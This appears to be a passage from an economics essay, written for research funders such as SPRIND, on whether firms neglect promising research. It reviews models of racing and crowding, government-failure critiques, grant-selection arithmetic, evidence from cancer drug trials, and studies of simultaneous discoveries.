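Bryan and colleagues looked for this pattern in early Covid-19 research, using a commercial database of drug projects. They ended their sample in June 2020 because large government subsidies for vaccines were beginning to change firms' incentives. Vaccines made up 46% of projects before 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% after it. Many of the later entrants had no experience with vaccines, which explains part of the fall. But among firms that had worked on both vaccines and infectious diseases, the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% to 51%. Racing would produce this fall, because a firm that entered after March could expect many more rivals. The fall could also mean that the firms best at making vaccines had started early. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, since only 80 projects came from experienced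 firms.

To estimate the size of the effect, Bryan and colleagues built a model in which firms arrive one at a time and choose between a vaccine and another kind of drug. Each firm considers its own costs, the number of firms already at work and the number likely to follow. The model infers the value of a vaccine from these choices. Many firms chose vaccines despite slower development and heavy competition, so they must have expected a vaccine to be worth much more than another drug, about 41 times as much. A planner assigning the same 347 projects would have put about 140 on vaccines, 74% more than the 81 the market put there. In a similar comparison between new compounds and existing drugs tried on a new disease, the planner would have put 17% more firms on new compounds than the market did.

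Most of the vaccine shortfall didn't come from racing. If firms had captured the full social value of their inventions, 134 would have worked on vaccines, and racing would have kept about six others away. Those six are 10.2% of the original shortfall. For new compounds, the original shortfall was smaller, and 34% of it would have remained.

The 74% depends heavily on Bryan and colleagues' assumption that every Covid-19 treatment was worth 2.7 times as much to society as to its inventor. That ratio comes from the distribution of incomes in the United States, not from anything firms did in the pandemic. If it were 1, the planner would have moved less than one additional firm to vaccines. The ratio matters even though it is the same for vaccines and other drugs. Multiplying both values by 2.7 widens the difference between them but doesn't change the extra cost inexperienced firms face for a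 vaccine, so the vaccine becomes worth that cost for more firms.

The model also assumes that all firms seek profit, differ only in their costs and get their chance to enter at random. It assumes that vaccines and drugs are as hard to develop as they have been historically, and that the first discovery makes the alternative worthless. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is literally true, but their results hardly changed when they let a second invention keep half its value, or made discoveries 50% faster. A version in which firms ignored their competitors fitted the data worse, with a mean squared error 2.6 times as large, which is some support for the idea that firms respond to expected rivals.

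Even if the estimates are right, they support only the claim that firms invest too little in a slow and valuable approach, since 81 vaccine projects are too many to count as neglect. That claim is easier to believe than the claim that firms don't invest in such approaches at all.

### When firms crowd into the best areas

Racing draws firms to easy projects, but Bryan and Lemus, in *The direction of innovation* (2017), found that firms may also favour difficult ones when they can capture a larger share of a difficult invention's value than of an easy one's. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain neglect. Too many firms may work on a hard problem if they can get a strong patent on the solution, and too few on an easier problem if anyone could copy the solution.

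Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, describe a distortion that leaves out a different set of approaches. In their simplest example, two researchers choose between two problems. Let one be worth 10 and the other 5, and suppose that a researcher working alone has a 40% chance of solving either. Two working on the same problem have only a 50% chance between them, because they partly duplicate each other's work, and each is equally likely to win the prize. (These numbers are again only illustrative.)

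If one researcher is already working on the more valuable problem, a second who joins expects to earn 2.5, which is half of the pair's 50% chance at 10. The second researcher joins because the other problem would bring only 2 on average. But joining raises the chance of a solution only from 40% to 50%, which is worth 1 to society, and the remaining 1.5 comes out of the first researcher's expected earnings. Society would get 6 on average with one researcher on each problem, but gets 5 with both on the same one. Better patents wouldn't help, since the solver already receives the full value. The crowding happens because nobody owns a problem before it is solved, so nobody can limit how many researchers work on it.

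Their full model adds time and a cost of moving to a new problem. When one researcher succeeds, all the others in that area incur this cost, so the total loss is larger in a crowded area. Firms also see no benefit in leaving a good problem for later, because someone else would probably solve it. In a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values, competition delivers only about 28% of the value that the best allocation of researchers would.

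However, that figure is little evidence of neglect, because it comes from a version of the model in which competition leaves exactly the same problems untouched as a planner would. New problems keep arriving in that version, and the whole loss comes from the cost of moving researchers in and out of crowded areas. In a simpler version, where researchers stay put after a discovery, competition leaves some areas empty that a planner would fill, but the loss is much smaller. With one plausible spread of values, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one.

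The models lead to different conclusions about an approach that firms have left alone:

| Model | Approaches that get too little work | What a funder can infer from their neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Basic research and other work that is hard to charge for | Very little, since firms would pass over good and bad examples alike |
| Bryan and colleagues | Slow, valuable projects with a quicker substitute | The approach may be the best one available |
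| Hopenhayn and Squintani | Areas with lower returns than the popular ones | The approach is probably worse than the popular ones, but one more researcher may add more there |

If Hopenhayn and Squintani are right, a juror can accept that firms have picked the best areas and still fund something else, because the next euro may do more good there. The firms' ranking of the areas can itself be wrong if Bryan and colleagues are right. In both models, easy problems attract too many researchers, but the models differ on crowding because their assumptions differ. Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate one another's work. Under those assumptions, society does best by putting everyone on one project and then moving them all to the next.

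In all of these models, firms know which projects exist and roughly what each would be worth. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly in their early papers. In many real cases, he wrote, the researchers had not imagined the path that eventually worked, so incentives can't explain why they neglected it.

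### What an incentive explanation has to predict

Defenders of efficient neglect have a good reply: anyone can tell an incentive story about any neglected idea. They can say that firms ignore a slow approach because they are racing, or a quick one because it is too easy to copy. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine can correctly say that a working one would ruin energy companies, and then claim that this is why they ignore it.

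The perpetual motion machine shows why such a story can't count in an idea's favour. At most, the story cancels the evidence from neglect and leaves the juror's estimate about where it started. To raise the estimate above that, the juror needs evidence about the approach itself, such as an experiment or a convincing theoretical argument.

An incentive explanation deserves that much credit only if it specifies a mechanism and predicts which approaches firms will and won't neglect. Some explanations have done this. Nelson's argument implies that firms active in many industries should do relatively more basic research, since they can use more of what they find, and Akcigit and colleagues confirmed this in the French data. If copying discourages research, inventors in countries with weak patents should turn to things they can keep secret. Bryan and colleagues cite historical work by Moser suggesting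 that they did; Swiss watches are one example. Economists have also used cancer trials to test whether firms avoid research that takes a long time to pay off.

These predictions all compare one kind of research with another. A juror can do the same on a small scale by looking for other approaches that share the supposed disadvantage. If firms fund several of these, the disadvantage doesn't explain why they ignore this one.

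### A test for incentive-driven neglect

Four questions cover the main mechanisms. Each comes with a reason to reject the explanation even when the answer is yes.

1. Is the approach slow? A long wait matters most when a quicker project would take away much of its value, as the drug did to the vaccine. If firms in the same field regularly fund work that takes as long and faces similar competition, slowness isn't the reason.
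2. Is it easy to copy? Ask whether a firm could patent the result, keep it secret or profit from it before rivals caught up. The explanation fails if one firm's own savings would repay the cost.
3. Is it hard to sell? The people who benefit may have no money, or may not be the firm's customers, as with a safety technique that mainly protects outsiders. If a government or an insurer already pays well for similar results, this explanation fails too.
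4. Would it harm the firm's existing products? This can explain neglect only by firms that have such products. If well-funded newcomers who could pursue the approach also leave it alone, something else must be putting them off.

If one of these explanations holds up, the neglect should barely lower the juror's estimate. If none does, and firms know about the approach and can pursue it, the juror should make the larger reduction.

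Suppose a new training method would cut computing costs tenfold, take a year to develop, and improve an AI company's existing models. The company wouldn't need to find a buyer, because it could use the method itself. If it spends €1 billion a year on training, it would save €900 million a year, or more than €17 million a week. It could therefore recover a €20 million research budget in under two weeks, even if every rival learned the method soon afterwards. If such companies had considered the method and turned it down, it is more likely because they didn't expect it to work than because it wouldn't pay.

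## The case that governments and philanthropists would choose worse

A juror may conclude that firms ignore an approach only because it wouldn't be profitable for them, and still not know whether it is any good. Critics of public research funding doubt that agencies like SPRIND can judge this. Economists call it government failure when public action meant to correct a market does worse than the market, and backing the wrong research is one way this can happen.

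### Unnecessary or badly aimed

In his Cato Unbound essay *The Case against Public Science*, the biochemist Terence Kealey argues mainly that public funding of science is unnecessary. He disputes Nelson and Arrow's assumption that rivals can copy research cheaply. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 48 products that companies had copied in the 1970s and found that copying cost 65% as much as the original invention on average and took 70% as long. Copiers also have to employ researchers who know the field well enough to understand the discovery. Kealey puts the cost of employing them at the remaining 35%, which would make copying as expensive as inventing, but he cites no measurement of it.

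He adds that British and American growth has stayed at about 2% a year since 1830, with no rise when governments began paying for research on a large scale. The economist Jeffrey Miron makes the same point in an article for the Cato Institute (2023), reporting that American output per person grew by 1.96% a year from 1870 to 1948 and by 2% from 1949 to 2022. Nobody knows how fast output would have grown without the public money, so the comparison is weak evidence.

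Even if Kealey and Miron are right about this, it doesn't help the juror, who has a budget and must decide which teams to fund. Kealey's other claim, that governments aim their research money badly, is relevant to that decision. In *No to ARPA*, he attacked Britain's plan to spend £800 million on a copy of ARPA, the American defence research agency founded in 1958. He listed four British technological firsts from the post-war decades that failed commercially: Ferranti's commercial mainframe computer, the Comet jet airliner, the Calder Hall nuclear power station and the supersonic Concorde.

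Kealey thinks ARPA itself did little better. In 1969 a Pentagon study called Project Hindsight traced twenty weapons systems back to 700 research events and found that only two of the events were pure science. Congress then stopped ARPA from funding pure research, and many of the researchers it had supported moved to Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, where they developed much of the modern personal computer. Kealey concludes that the computing revolution happened because the government withdrew.

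The Xerox story can also support the opposite conclusion, because ARPA, a public agency, had funded many of these researchers before the company hired them. The British failures are better evidence that governments choose badly, but they were large engineering projects that the state wanted for prestige, and Kealey doesn't compare them with the failures of private firms. To find out whether a funder of neglected research would also choose badly, we have to look at how it chooses.

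### What applicants know and what firms leave behind

A funder usually knows less about a proposal than the person who wrote it. Stiglitz and Wallsten point out in *Public-Private Technology Partnerships* that a firm knows far more than the government about whether its invention will sell, and has a reason to make whatever forecast will win the grant. A team that has run its pilot experiment six times might likewise describe only the run that worked.

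This ignorance does more harm when others have chosen first. Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows more than the other, so that the worse cases are the most likely to come forward. If an insurer can't tell who is ill, for example, a policy at an average price will attract mainly people who expect to need it. In research, firms and private investors take the proposals they think will succeed, and a public funder chooses from the rest without knowing why the others turned them down. In the earlier example, the firms' choices cut the promising share from 10% to 2.3%, so a funder exactly as skilled as the firms would have a lower success rate.

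Grants attract some good proposals too, because they are cheaper than other money. But a firm may apply for a grant to do something it would have done anyway. Stiglitz and Wallsten conclude that an agency should fund the best of the proposals that nobody else would fund, rather than the best it receives. Officials have little reason to follow this advice. They are criticised when a project fails but don't get rich when one succeeds brilliantly, so they favour projects that will probably succeed. Firms are likely to fund many of those themselves.

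Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021), in *Government Financing of R&D*, say that a government agency should leave the projects most likely to succeed to private investors, reject the hopeless ones, and fund those in between that would benefit others. They model an agency that knows nothing about a project's chance of success, and examine whether a well-designed loan could make applicants sort themselves.

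Suppose a project costs €1 million. If it succeeds, it earns its owner €10 million and is worth another €30 million to everyone else. Investors will back it if its chance of success is above 10%, but it is worthwhile for society at anything above 2.5%. A funding agency offers to pay all but €1,000 of the cost in return for all but €40,000 of the owner's earnings if the project succeeds. An applicant who knows the chance is 1% would risk €1,000 for an average return of €400, and so stays away. At 5%, the average return is €2,000, so the applicant accepts. At 20%, the applicant does far better with private investors, because the project's average earnings exceed its cost by €1 million.

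The loan therefore attracts almost exactly the right projects, even though the agency can't judge their chances. However, applicants with so little to gain have little reason to work hard, so Lach and colleagues sometimes prefer a loan with a lower interest rate and a larger contribution from the applicant. The method also requires applicants to know their own chances, and it works only if success earns money that the agency can share. It can't sort proposals for a training method that everyone will copy for free, so the funder has to rely on its own research taste for those.

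### How much taste a funder needs

Suppose a funder approves 60% of promising proposals, which all succeed, and 30% of unpromising ones, which return nothing. The table applies these assumptions to the two pools of neglected proposals from the earlier calculations. The break-even multiple is how many times its cost each success must be worth to society for the grants as a whole to break even.

| | Firms took most of the promising proposals | Success wouldn't pay firms |
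|---|---|---|
| Neglected proposals | 20 promising, 855 unpromising | 90 promising, 855 unpromising |
| Proposals the funder approves | 12 promising, about 257 unpromising | 54 promising, about 257 unpromising |
| Share of grants that succeed | 4.5% | 17% |
| Break-even multiple | 22 | 6 |
| Share that succeed if the funder has no taste | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Break-even multiple with no taste | 44 | 10.5 |

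A funder with no taste does no better than one drawing proposals from a hat. In general, if the pool holds G promising and B unpromising proposals, the break-even multiple is

1 + B / (G × L),

where L is the likelihood ratio of an approval, the funder's approval rate for promising proposals divided by its rate for unpromising ones. Here L is 60% divided by 30%, or 2, and with no taste it is 1.

In this example, the reason for the neglect matters more than the funder's taste. Good taste roughly halves the multiple a funder needs, but choosing from approaches that wouldn't pay firms, instead of from the firms' rejects, cuts it to about a quarter. A funder choosing at random from the approaches that wouldn't pay needs a multiple of 10.5, while a funder with good taste choosing from the rejects needs 22.

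How much taste a funder needs also depends on what a success is worth. The approaches in the earlier examples cost €20 million each and were worth €1 billion, or 50 times their cost, if they worked. At that value, choosing at random breaks even in both pools. If a success is worth only ten times its cost, the funder needs an L of about 4.8 in the first pool but hardly more than 1 in the second. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for research of moderate value that firms would have been glad to profit from.

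The 60% and 30% have to hold among the proposals that firms have left, which is difficult. If the funder's reviewers look for the same signs of quality as the companies did, they will struggle to tell the remaining proposals apart, because the companies have already used those signs to pick out the best ones. A jury of former lab staff might be excellent at judging AI research in general and still be almost unable to identify the good proposals among those the labs rejected. To do that, it would need some knowledge or method that the labs lacked.

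Even without this handicap, real reviewers may do worse than the funder in the example. Given one promising and one unpromising proposal, that funder would prefer the promising one about 65% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, calculated a similar measure for 102,740 medical research grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. The reviewers' scores distinguished the more cited half from the less cited half with an accuracy of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A funder that approved 54% of promising proposals and 46% of unpromising ones would be equally accurate, and its break-even multiples would be about 37 and 9.

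This understates reviewers' judgment, because these grants had already passed the hardest part of the selection. Fang and colleagues agree that reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones across the full range. Citations are also a poor measure of what research is worth to society.

AI research offers similar evidence. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed experts 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had scored better on standard tests. Majority votes of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The best expert on each topic reached 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked these experts after seeing the results. A language model that Wen and colleagues trained on past results reached 64.4%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*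 (2026) reports that a much smaller model reached 77.1% on a different set of comparisons. A funder that lacks research taste might therefore be able to compensate in part by using such a model. But predicting which of two methods will score higher is a much narrower task than judging whether a whole approach deserves funding, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

Adding reviewers can also help, since reviewers often disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found only moderate reliability. Using the levels of agreement between single reviewers found in earlier studies, they calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application for good reliability. Averaging their scores reduces random error, but not a prejudice that all the reviewers share.

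Where reviewers can spot bad proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can use their judgment to reject the bad ones and then choose among the rest at random. Fang and colleagues suggest a lottery among the top 20%. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing something similar in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. Its reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a lottery decides among the rest.

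### Knowing when to stop

A funder that often chose badly could still do well if it dropped its mistakes quickly. A company that keeps spending on a failed product eventually runs out of money, but a public programme can continue for as long as a legislature funds it. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six American programmes, including the space shuttle, communications satellites and synthetic fuels. Cohen told the journalist Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that the government had failed to change course in four of the six when the evidence turned against them.

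One was the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. In the 1960s the government expected fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming nuclear industry, so developing one seemed sensible. By 1975 all three expectations had proved wrong, but the government kept trying to build a demonstration reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee for another eight years. As the estimated cost rose, the government cut the smaller research projects that might have improved a later reactor. Contractors across the country were working on Clinch River, which made the project hard for Congress to cancel.

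Cohen's complaint is that the government kept funding programmes for too long, not that it chose badly at the start. She doesn't count a programme as a failure merely because the technology didn't pay. A funder can address her complaint by deciding in advance when to stop. SPRIND, for example, holds two reviews that let it drop a team before paying out most of the money. Such reviews help only if the agency is willing to drop teams and a few months of work can show whether an approach is promising.

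### Politics and fashion

Miron argues that once a government pays for research, politics will influence which projects it chooses. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding of research on human embryonic stem cells under pressure from opponents of abortion. Interest groups can also lobby for their own research when other work deserves the money more. Miron also worries that a dominant funder reduces variety. Between 2010 and 2019, 200 organisations received 80% of the grants from the two main American agencies for medical and basic research, while the top 200 recipients of private donations received 33%. However, one large university can house hundreds of laboratories with different ideas, so this concentration is weak evidence that the research lacks variety.

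Political support can also come and go for reasons unrelated to the research. Cohen said that when the oil price fell, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and its funding collapsed. Stiglitz and Wallsten describe how agencies that try to resist political pressure can lose the support they need to survive. The Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky commercial research, set out to fund only projects with large benefits for others. From 1990 to 1995 it funded 280 of 2,210 applications, disappointing nearly two thousand applicants. It had few political allies, which left it vulnerable when control of Congress changed. A programme that spreads its money to win supporters is more likely to survive, but it will do less to correct market failures.

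Miron's argument applies much less to philanthropists, and he suggests private charity as an alternative to government. Philanthropists don't face elections, and they can support an unpopular idea for decades. But they can also follow the fashions of their own circle, and no voter or shareholder can remove them if they choose badly.

### Comparing real funders with real alternatives

Stiglitz and Wallsten argue that a public funder doesn't have to be better than the private sector at picking winners. The funder is looking for projects that would benefit society but wouldn't make a profit, and firms aren't trying to find those. SPRIND could be much worse than Google at spotting profitable technology and still find good approaches that Google had no reason to pursue. This is why the funder does so much better in the calculation's second pool.

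The reply weakens the argument from adverse selection, but not the other three. A funder seeking social value still knows less than its applicants and faces political pressure. Its results are also harder to judge than a firm's, because a freely copied training method has no sales by which to measure its value.

However, a funder's choices can inform others. *Adverse selection and financing of innovation* finds that when an agency screens applicants carefully, private investors can learn something useful about a project from the agency's decision to subsidize it. Under some conditions, this makes it easier for the firm to raise the rest of the money.

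The economist Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) is the classic warning against judging markets by an impossible standard. Arrow had concluded from the market's failings that governments or other non-profit bodies should finance invention. Demsetz replied that nobody can show this by examining the market alone. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares the mistake to that of a skating judge who sees one contestant stumble and gives the prize to the other without watching her skate.

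Demsetz answered Arrow's point about the lack of insurance against failed research by arguing that such insurance might cost more than it is worth, just as some iron ore stays in the ground because mining it is too expensive. He noted that government employees dislike risk too. So even if firms are too cautious, officials won't necessarily be bolder.

The rule that applies to Arrow's list of market failures also applies to Demsetz's side, so Kealey can't show that markets do better by listing governments' failures. Clinch River is a reason to expect waste from public programmes, but a fair comparison must also count the good research that would not have happened without those programmes.

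Because firms aren't working on a neglected approach, funding it should be compared with whatever else taxpayers or donors would do with the money. Suppose a success is worth 30 times its cost and the funder has the taste assumed above. If the funder chose from approaches that firms had rejected, it would produce about €1.34 of social value for each euro spent. That is worthwhile if a euro of public money costs society €1.20, including the harm done by taxes, but not if a philanthropist could produce €2 per euro by buying medicines. If the same funder chose from approaches that would be unprofitable for firms, it would produce about €5.20 per euro, which is more than either of those amounts.

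These returns depend on assumed approval rates, which vary by agency. Economists have studied how well some agencies, including the US Air Force and the energy research agency ARPA-E, choose what to fund. Their findings are better evidence about a funder's judgment than the examples of Concorde or the personal computer.

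## Whether firms outside AI pass over promising research

A public funder's prospects depend heavily on whether firms left an approach alone because it wouldn't be profitable or because it wouldn't work. We can't learn which is more common by checking how much of the skipped research would have succeeded, because nobody did it. If no company is testing a drug to prevent lung cancer, the reason could be that it would take too long to reach the market, that too few people would want it, or that biologists have no idea how to make one, and the lack of trials doesn't show which.

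Economists have dealt with this problem by studying cases where one possible reason for neglect varies while the others stay roughly the same. The best evidence comes from cancer drugs and from discoveries that two teams happened to make at the same time.

### Cancer trials and the cost of waiting

By 2015, US regulators had approved only six drugs to prevent any kind of cancer, and none to prevent lung cancer. In the previous five years they had approved eight new lung cancer treatments, all for patients with the most advanced disease. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) tested whether firms avoid research on prevention and early treatment because the trials take too long.

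A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this sooner when most patients would otherwise die within months than when most would live for a decade. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 are typical. A company paid for one, which took three years and tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. About 20% of patients with cancer at that stage survive for five years. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for the other, which took 18 years and tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. About 80% of those patients survive for five years.

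Because survival and waiting time are linked, Budish and colleagues could measure the missing research. Doctors classify cancers by organ and by how far they have spread, so the researchers could list the groups of patients that firms might have tried to help, including those that firms mostly ignored. They could then use each group's survival rate to estimate how long a trial would take, even if nobody had run one.

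Waiting hurts a firm more than it hurts society. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin. After a three-year trial, a company has 17 years of exclusive sales, but after an 18-year trial it has two. Patients go on benefiting after the patent ends. Managers may also care less about distant profits than the owners or society would want.

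Budish and colleagues put both reasons into a simple model. Let T be the length of the patent, t the number of years from filing to sale, and δ the value today of a benefit worth 1 in a year's time. If a firm is as patient as society and loses all its profits when the patent ends, its protected years make up this share of the drug's useful life, with later years counting for less:

1 − δ^(T − t)

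The table shows the value a firm places on its protected years, as a percentage of the value society places on all the years in which the drug is useful. For illustration, δ is 0.95 and an impatient firm values each further year of delay 3% less than society does.

| Years from filing to sale | Patient firm, 20-year patent | Impatient firm, 20-year patent | Impatient firm, protection that never ends |
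|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| 18 | 10% | 6% | 37% |

If a drug takes 18 years to reach the market instead of three, a firm with a 20-year patent loses most of its reason to develop it, even if the firm is patient and the drug is just as useful once it arrives.

### Which patients got the trials

Budish and colleagues matched a government register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

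| Aim of the trial | Patients surviving five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | Few | 17,679 |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevent cancer | Does not apply | 523 |

They also divided patients into 201 groups by organ and stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life they lost made little difference. The pattern also held when they excluded cancers that had spread to distant organs, so it doesn't just reflect a special interest in dying patients.

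These figures alone don't show that firms neglect good research. Early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs. And even a government that cared only about patients would rather have a treatment in three years than an equally good one in 18.

For some cancers, however, companies can use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, instead of waiting for deaths. Doctors can tell from blood cell counts and bone marrow samples whether a leukaemia is in remission, and US regulators accept remission as evidence that a drug works. Budish and colleagues found that 92% of the blood cancer approvals they checked relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

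Blood cancers, for which there is a quicker way to finish a trial, had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Among blood cancers, those whose patients lived longer did not have fewer trials and, if anything, had more. This suggests that firms did not ignore slow cancers only because there was nothing to find, since a quicker way to finish trials would then have made little difference.

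Among the deadliest cancers, where patients die quickly and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This suggests that blood cancers don't attract more trials just because they are easier to study, for instance because doctors can take samples easily, since that should have led to more trials for the deadliest ones too. The slow blood cancers alone may still be unusually treatable, but a general shortage of ideas or customers is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting a year from the wait raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

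### Public trials and the six prevention drugs

Evidence from surrogate endpoints shows that long waits reduce research, but not that firms overreact to them. To examine whether they do, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of public trials fell by 8.6% and the number of private trials by 13%, so about a third of the fall in private trials did not occur in public ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

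At those rates, public sponsors would run about 40% fewer trials, and firms about 55% fewer, for patients with a 70% chance of surviving five years than for patients with a 10% chance. For the patients with better odds, firms would then run roughly a quarter fewer trials than if they had reacted to the wait as public sponsors did. Here, as in the Covid-19 estimates, firms do too little of the work but still do some.

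The register lists a sponsor for only about half the trials, though this affects the comparison only if the missing sponsors are related to survival. Public agencies may also have chosen long trials because firms avoided them. In that case firms would still be underinvesting, but the difference between public and private trials wouldn't measure by how much.

Firms come closer to completely neglecting cancer prevention. Four of the six approved prevention drugs relied on surrogate endpoints. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, could show that their vaccines prevented infection with human papillomavirus, without waiting to see whether women developed cancer. Public money paid for the main trials of the other two drugs. One was tamoxifen, which was already on sale as a breast cancer treatment when the trial showed that it could also prevent the disease in women at high risk.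 No company had developed a prevention drug without a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

There are only six drugs, and because all of them succeeded, they don't show how many other prevention drugs would have failed. But the two that depended on public trials show that useful prevention was possible where firms had not paid for the necessary research.

None of these comparisons can separate the effect of short-termism from that of the patent rules, since both would make firms avoid long trials. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, noted that the estimates are not direct evidence about patents. Starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale would remove the patent rules' effect but not short-termism. Whichever the cause, a firm that avoids long trials may be serving its shareholders well. Drug Discovery News quotes Williams saying that the finding "doesn't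 mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

### What the 890,000 lost years measure

Budish and colleagues also estimated how much longer patients would have lived if trials had been quicker. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the difference was largest where patients already lived longest. If survival for other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers, they estimate that five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which they convert into 1.07 extra years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, this adds up to about 890,000 years. At $100,000 a year, those years are worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

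Budish and colleagues warn against attributing this whole figure to firms' bad incentives. Quicker trials would help patients even if firms already chose as society would want, because good drugs would arrive sooner. Only an unknown part of the 890,000 years comes from firms avoiding long projects more than society would.

### Diseases that nobody knows how to treat

Many other gaps in drug research exist because the science is too weak. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) found both scientific and commercial reasons why drug companies' spending doesn't match patients' needs. An investor told its committee that he starts from "something new that gives us the opportunity to do something about it", rather than from unmet need or the burden of disease.

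Companies spent roughly $42.5 billion on Alzheimer's research between 1995 and 2021, and the US National Institutes of Health spends about $3.8 billion a year on it. But only two of the eight approved drugs slow the disease, and patients may not notice the difference. If companies had neglected the disease, critics could have blamed slow trials and impatient shareholders, and would probably have overestimated how much good the missing research would have done.

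But the National Academies also suggest that the money may not have gone to the most promising science. The theory that the protein amyloid-beta causes the disease has dominated the field, although not all researchers accept it. A disease can therefore attract billions of dollars while good approaches to it remain neglected. A juror has to ask about the particular approach, not just the field.

Chronic pain is harder to classify. About 51.6 million Americans live with it, but researchers must rely on patients' own ratings, which vary so much that even a good drug may fail to show a clear benefit. This scientific difficulty discourages firms because it makes trials riskier and more expensive, but it doesn't make a treatment impossible.

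### When two teams make the same discovery

Drug companies know that early-stage cancer exists, but firms may also neglect an approach because they haven't noticed it or don't take it seriously, which is just as hard to measure. If inventors cite company research more often than university research in their patents, that may be because companies study more practical questions.

In *Made in Academia*, Bikard (2018) avoided this problem by studying discoveries that a university team and a company team made independently at about the same time. To find them, he looked for papers that other scientists consistently cited together, which suggests that those scientists were crediting both teams. Starting from 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals, he found 39 such discoveries. The matching papers came out 2.2 months apart on average, and in 24 cases a journal printed them back to back.

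In one pair of papers, researchers at Millennium Pharmaceuticals and at Rockefeller University each reported that a mutation in the receptor for the hormone leptin explains why a certain strain of diabetic mice is obese. When a company called X-Ceptor patented a method for treating obesity and other diseases, it cited the Millennium paper but not the Rockefeller one.

Because both papers report essentially the same finding, the merit of the discovery can't explain why inventors cite one more than the other. But scientists who compared such pairs without knowing who had written the papers found the university ones more detailed, and Bikard allowed for this and other differences in style.

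Across 479 patents, inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university paper than the company one. When they cited only one, it was twice as likely to be the company's. The gap remained when Bikard left out inventors who had written papers with any of the authors, and it also appeared for papers from the most prominent universities. University inventors showed it too, though the evidence for them is weaker.

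In interviews, inventors said they doubted that academic results would hold up. They have some reason for doubt, since estimates of the share of academic findings that other researchers can reproduce range from 11% to 49%. Bikard accepts that paying less attention to academic papers could be a good strategy. If so, it would serve inventors well on average but mislead them about these particular discoveries.

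The study also can't show that anyone missed a good idea. In every case, a company had made the same discovery, so an inventor who ignored the university's paper could learn the same thing from the company's. The losses would occur when only a university had made the discovery, but those cases have no company paper for comparison.

Even so, a discount of this size could matter to SPRIND's juror. Suppose all 1,000 proposals in the first calculation came from universities, and this made firms 23% less likely to take up each one. Firms would then neglect about 38 promising proposals and 865 unpromising ones, and the chance that a neglected proposal is promising would be 4.2% instead of 2.3%. This assumes that firms' investments fall as much as inventors' citations do, which nobody has tested.

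### Work from industrial hubs

Bikard and Marx (2019), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, studied whether companies favour academic work from certain places. They defined a hub as the area within 50 miles of a city that produces more than 5% of companies' patents in a narrow technology. For example, a university paper on chipmaking comes from a hub if its author works in Dallas, which has many chip companies, but not if its author works in Boston.

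Only 3.8% of the 10.2 million academic papers they studied came from hubs, but company patents cited those papers far more often. The difference shrinks as the papers being compared become more alike:

| Papers compared | How often company patents cite hub papers, relative to others |
|---|---|
| All papers | 4.6 times as often |
| Papers from the same year, allowing for whether they are American | 3.4 times |
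| Also of similar quality, practical relevance and prestige | 2.1 times |
| Papers reporting the same discovery | About 1.1 times |

The last row comes from 147 simultaneous discoveries. It probably understates how much firms favour hubs, because these discoveries appeared in prominent papers that companies would have noticed anyway. The 2.1 figure probably overstates it, because Bikard and Marx could measure quality and practical relevance only roughly. The true figure for an ordinary paper is probably somewhere in between.

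Much of the original difference therefore reflects the research itself. Other scientists cited hub papers 81% more often, and the papers' subjects were 28% more applied. Supporters of efficient neglect would expect this, because it means companies look hardest where useful work is most common. Companies that relied most on hubs also tended to hold more patents, and more influential ones, though this doesn't show that relying on hubs helped them.

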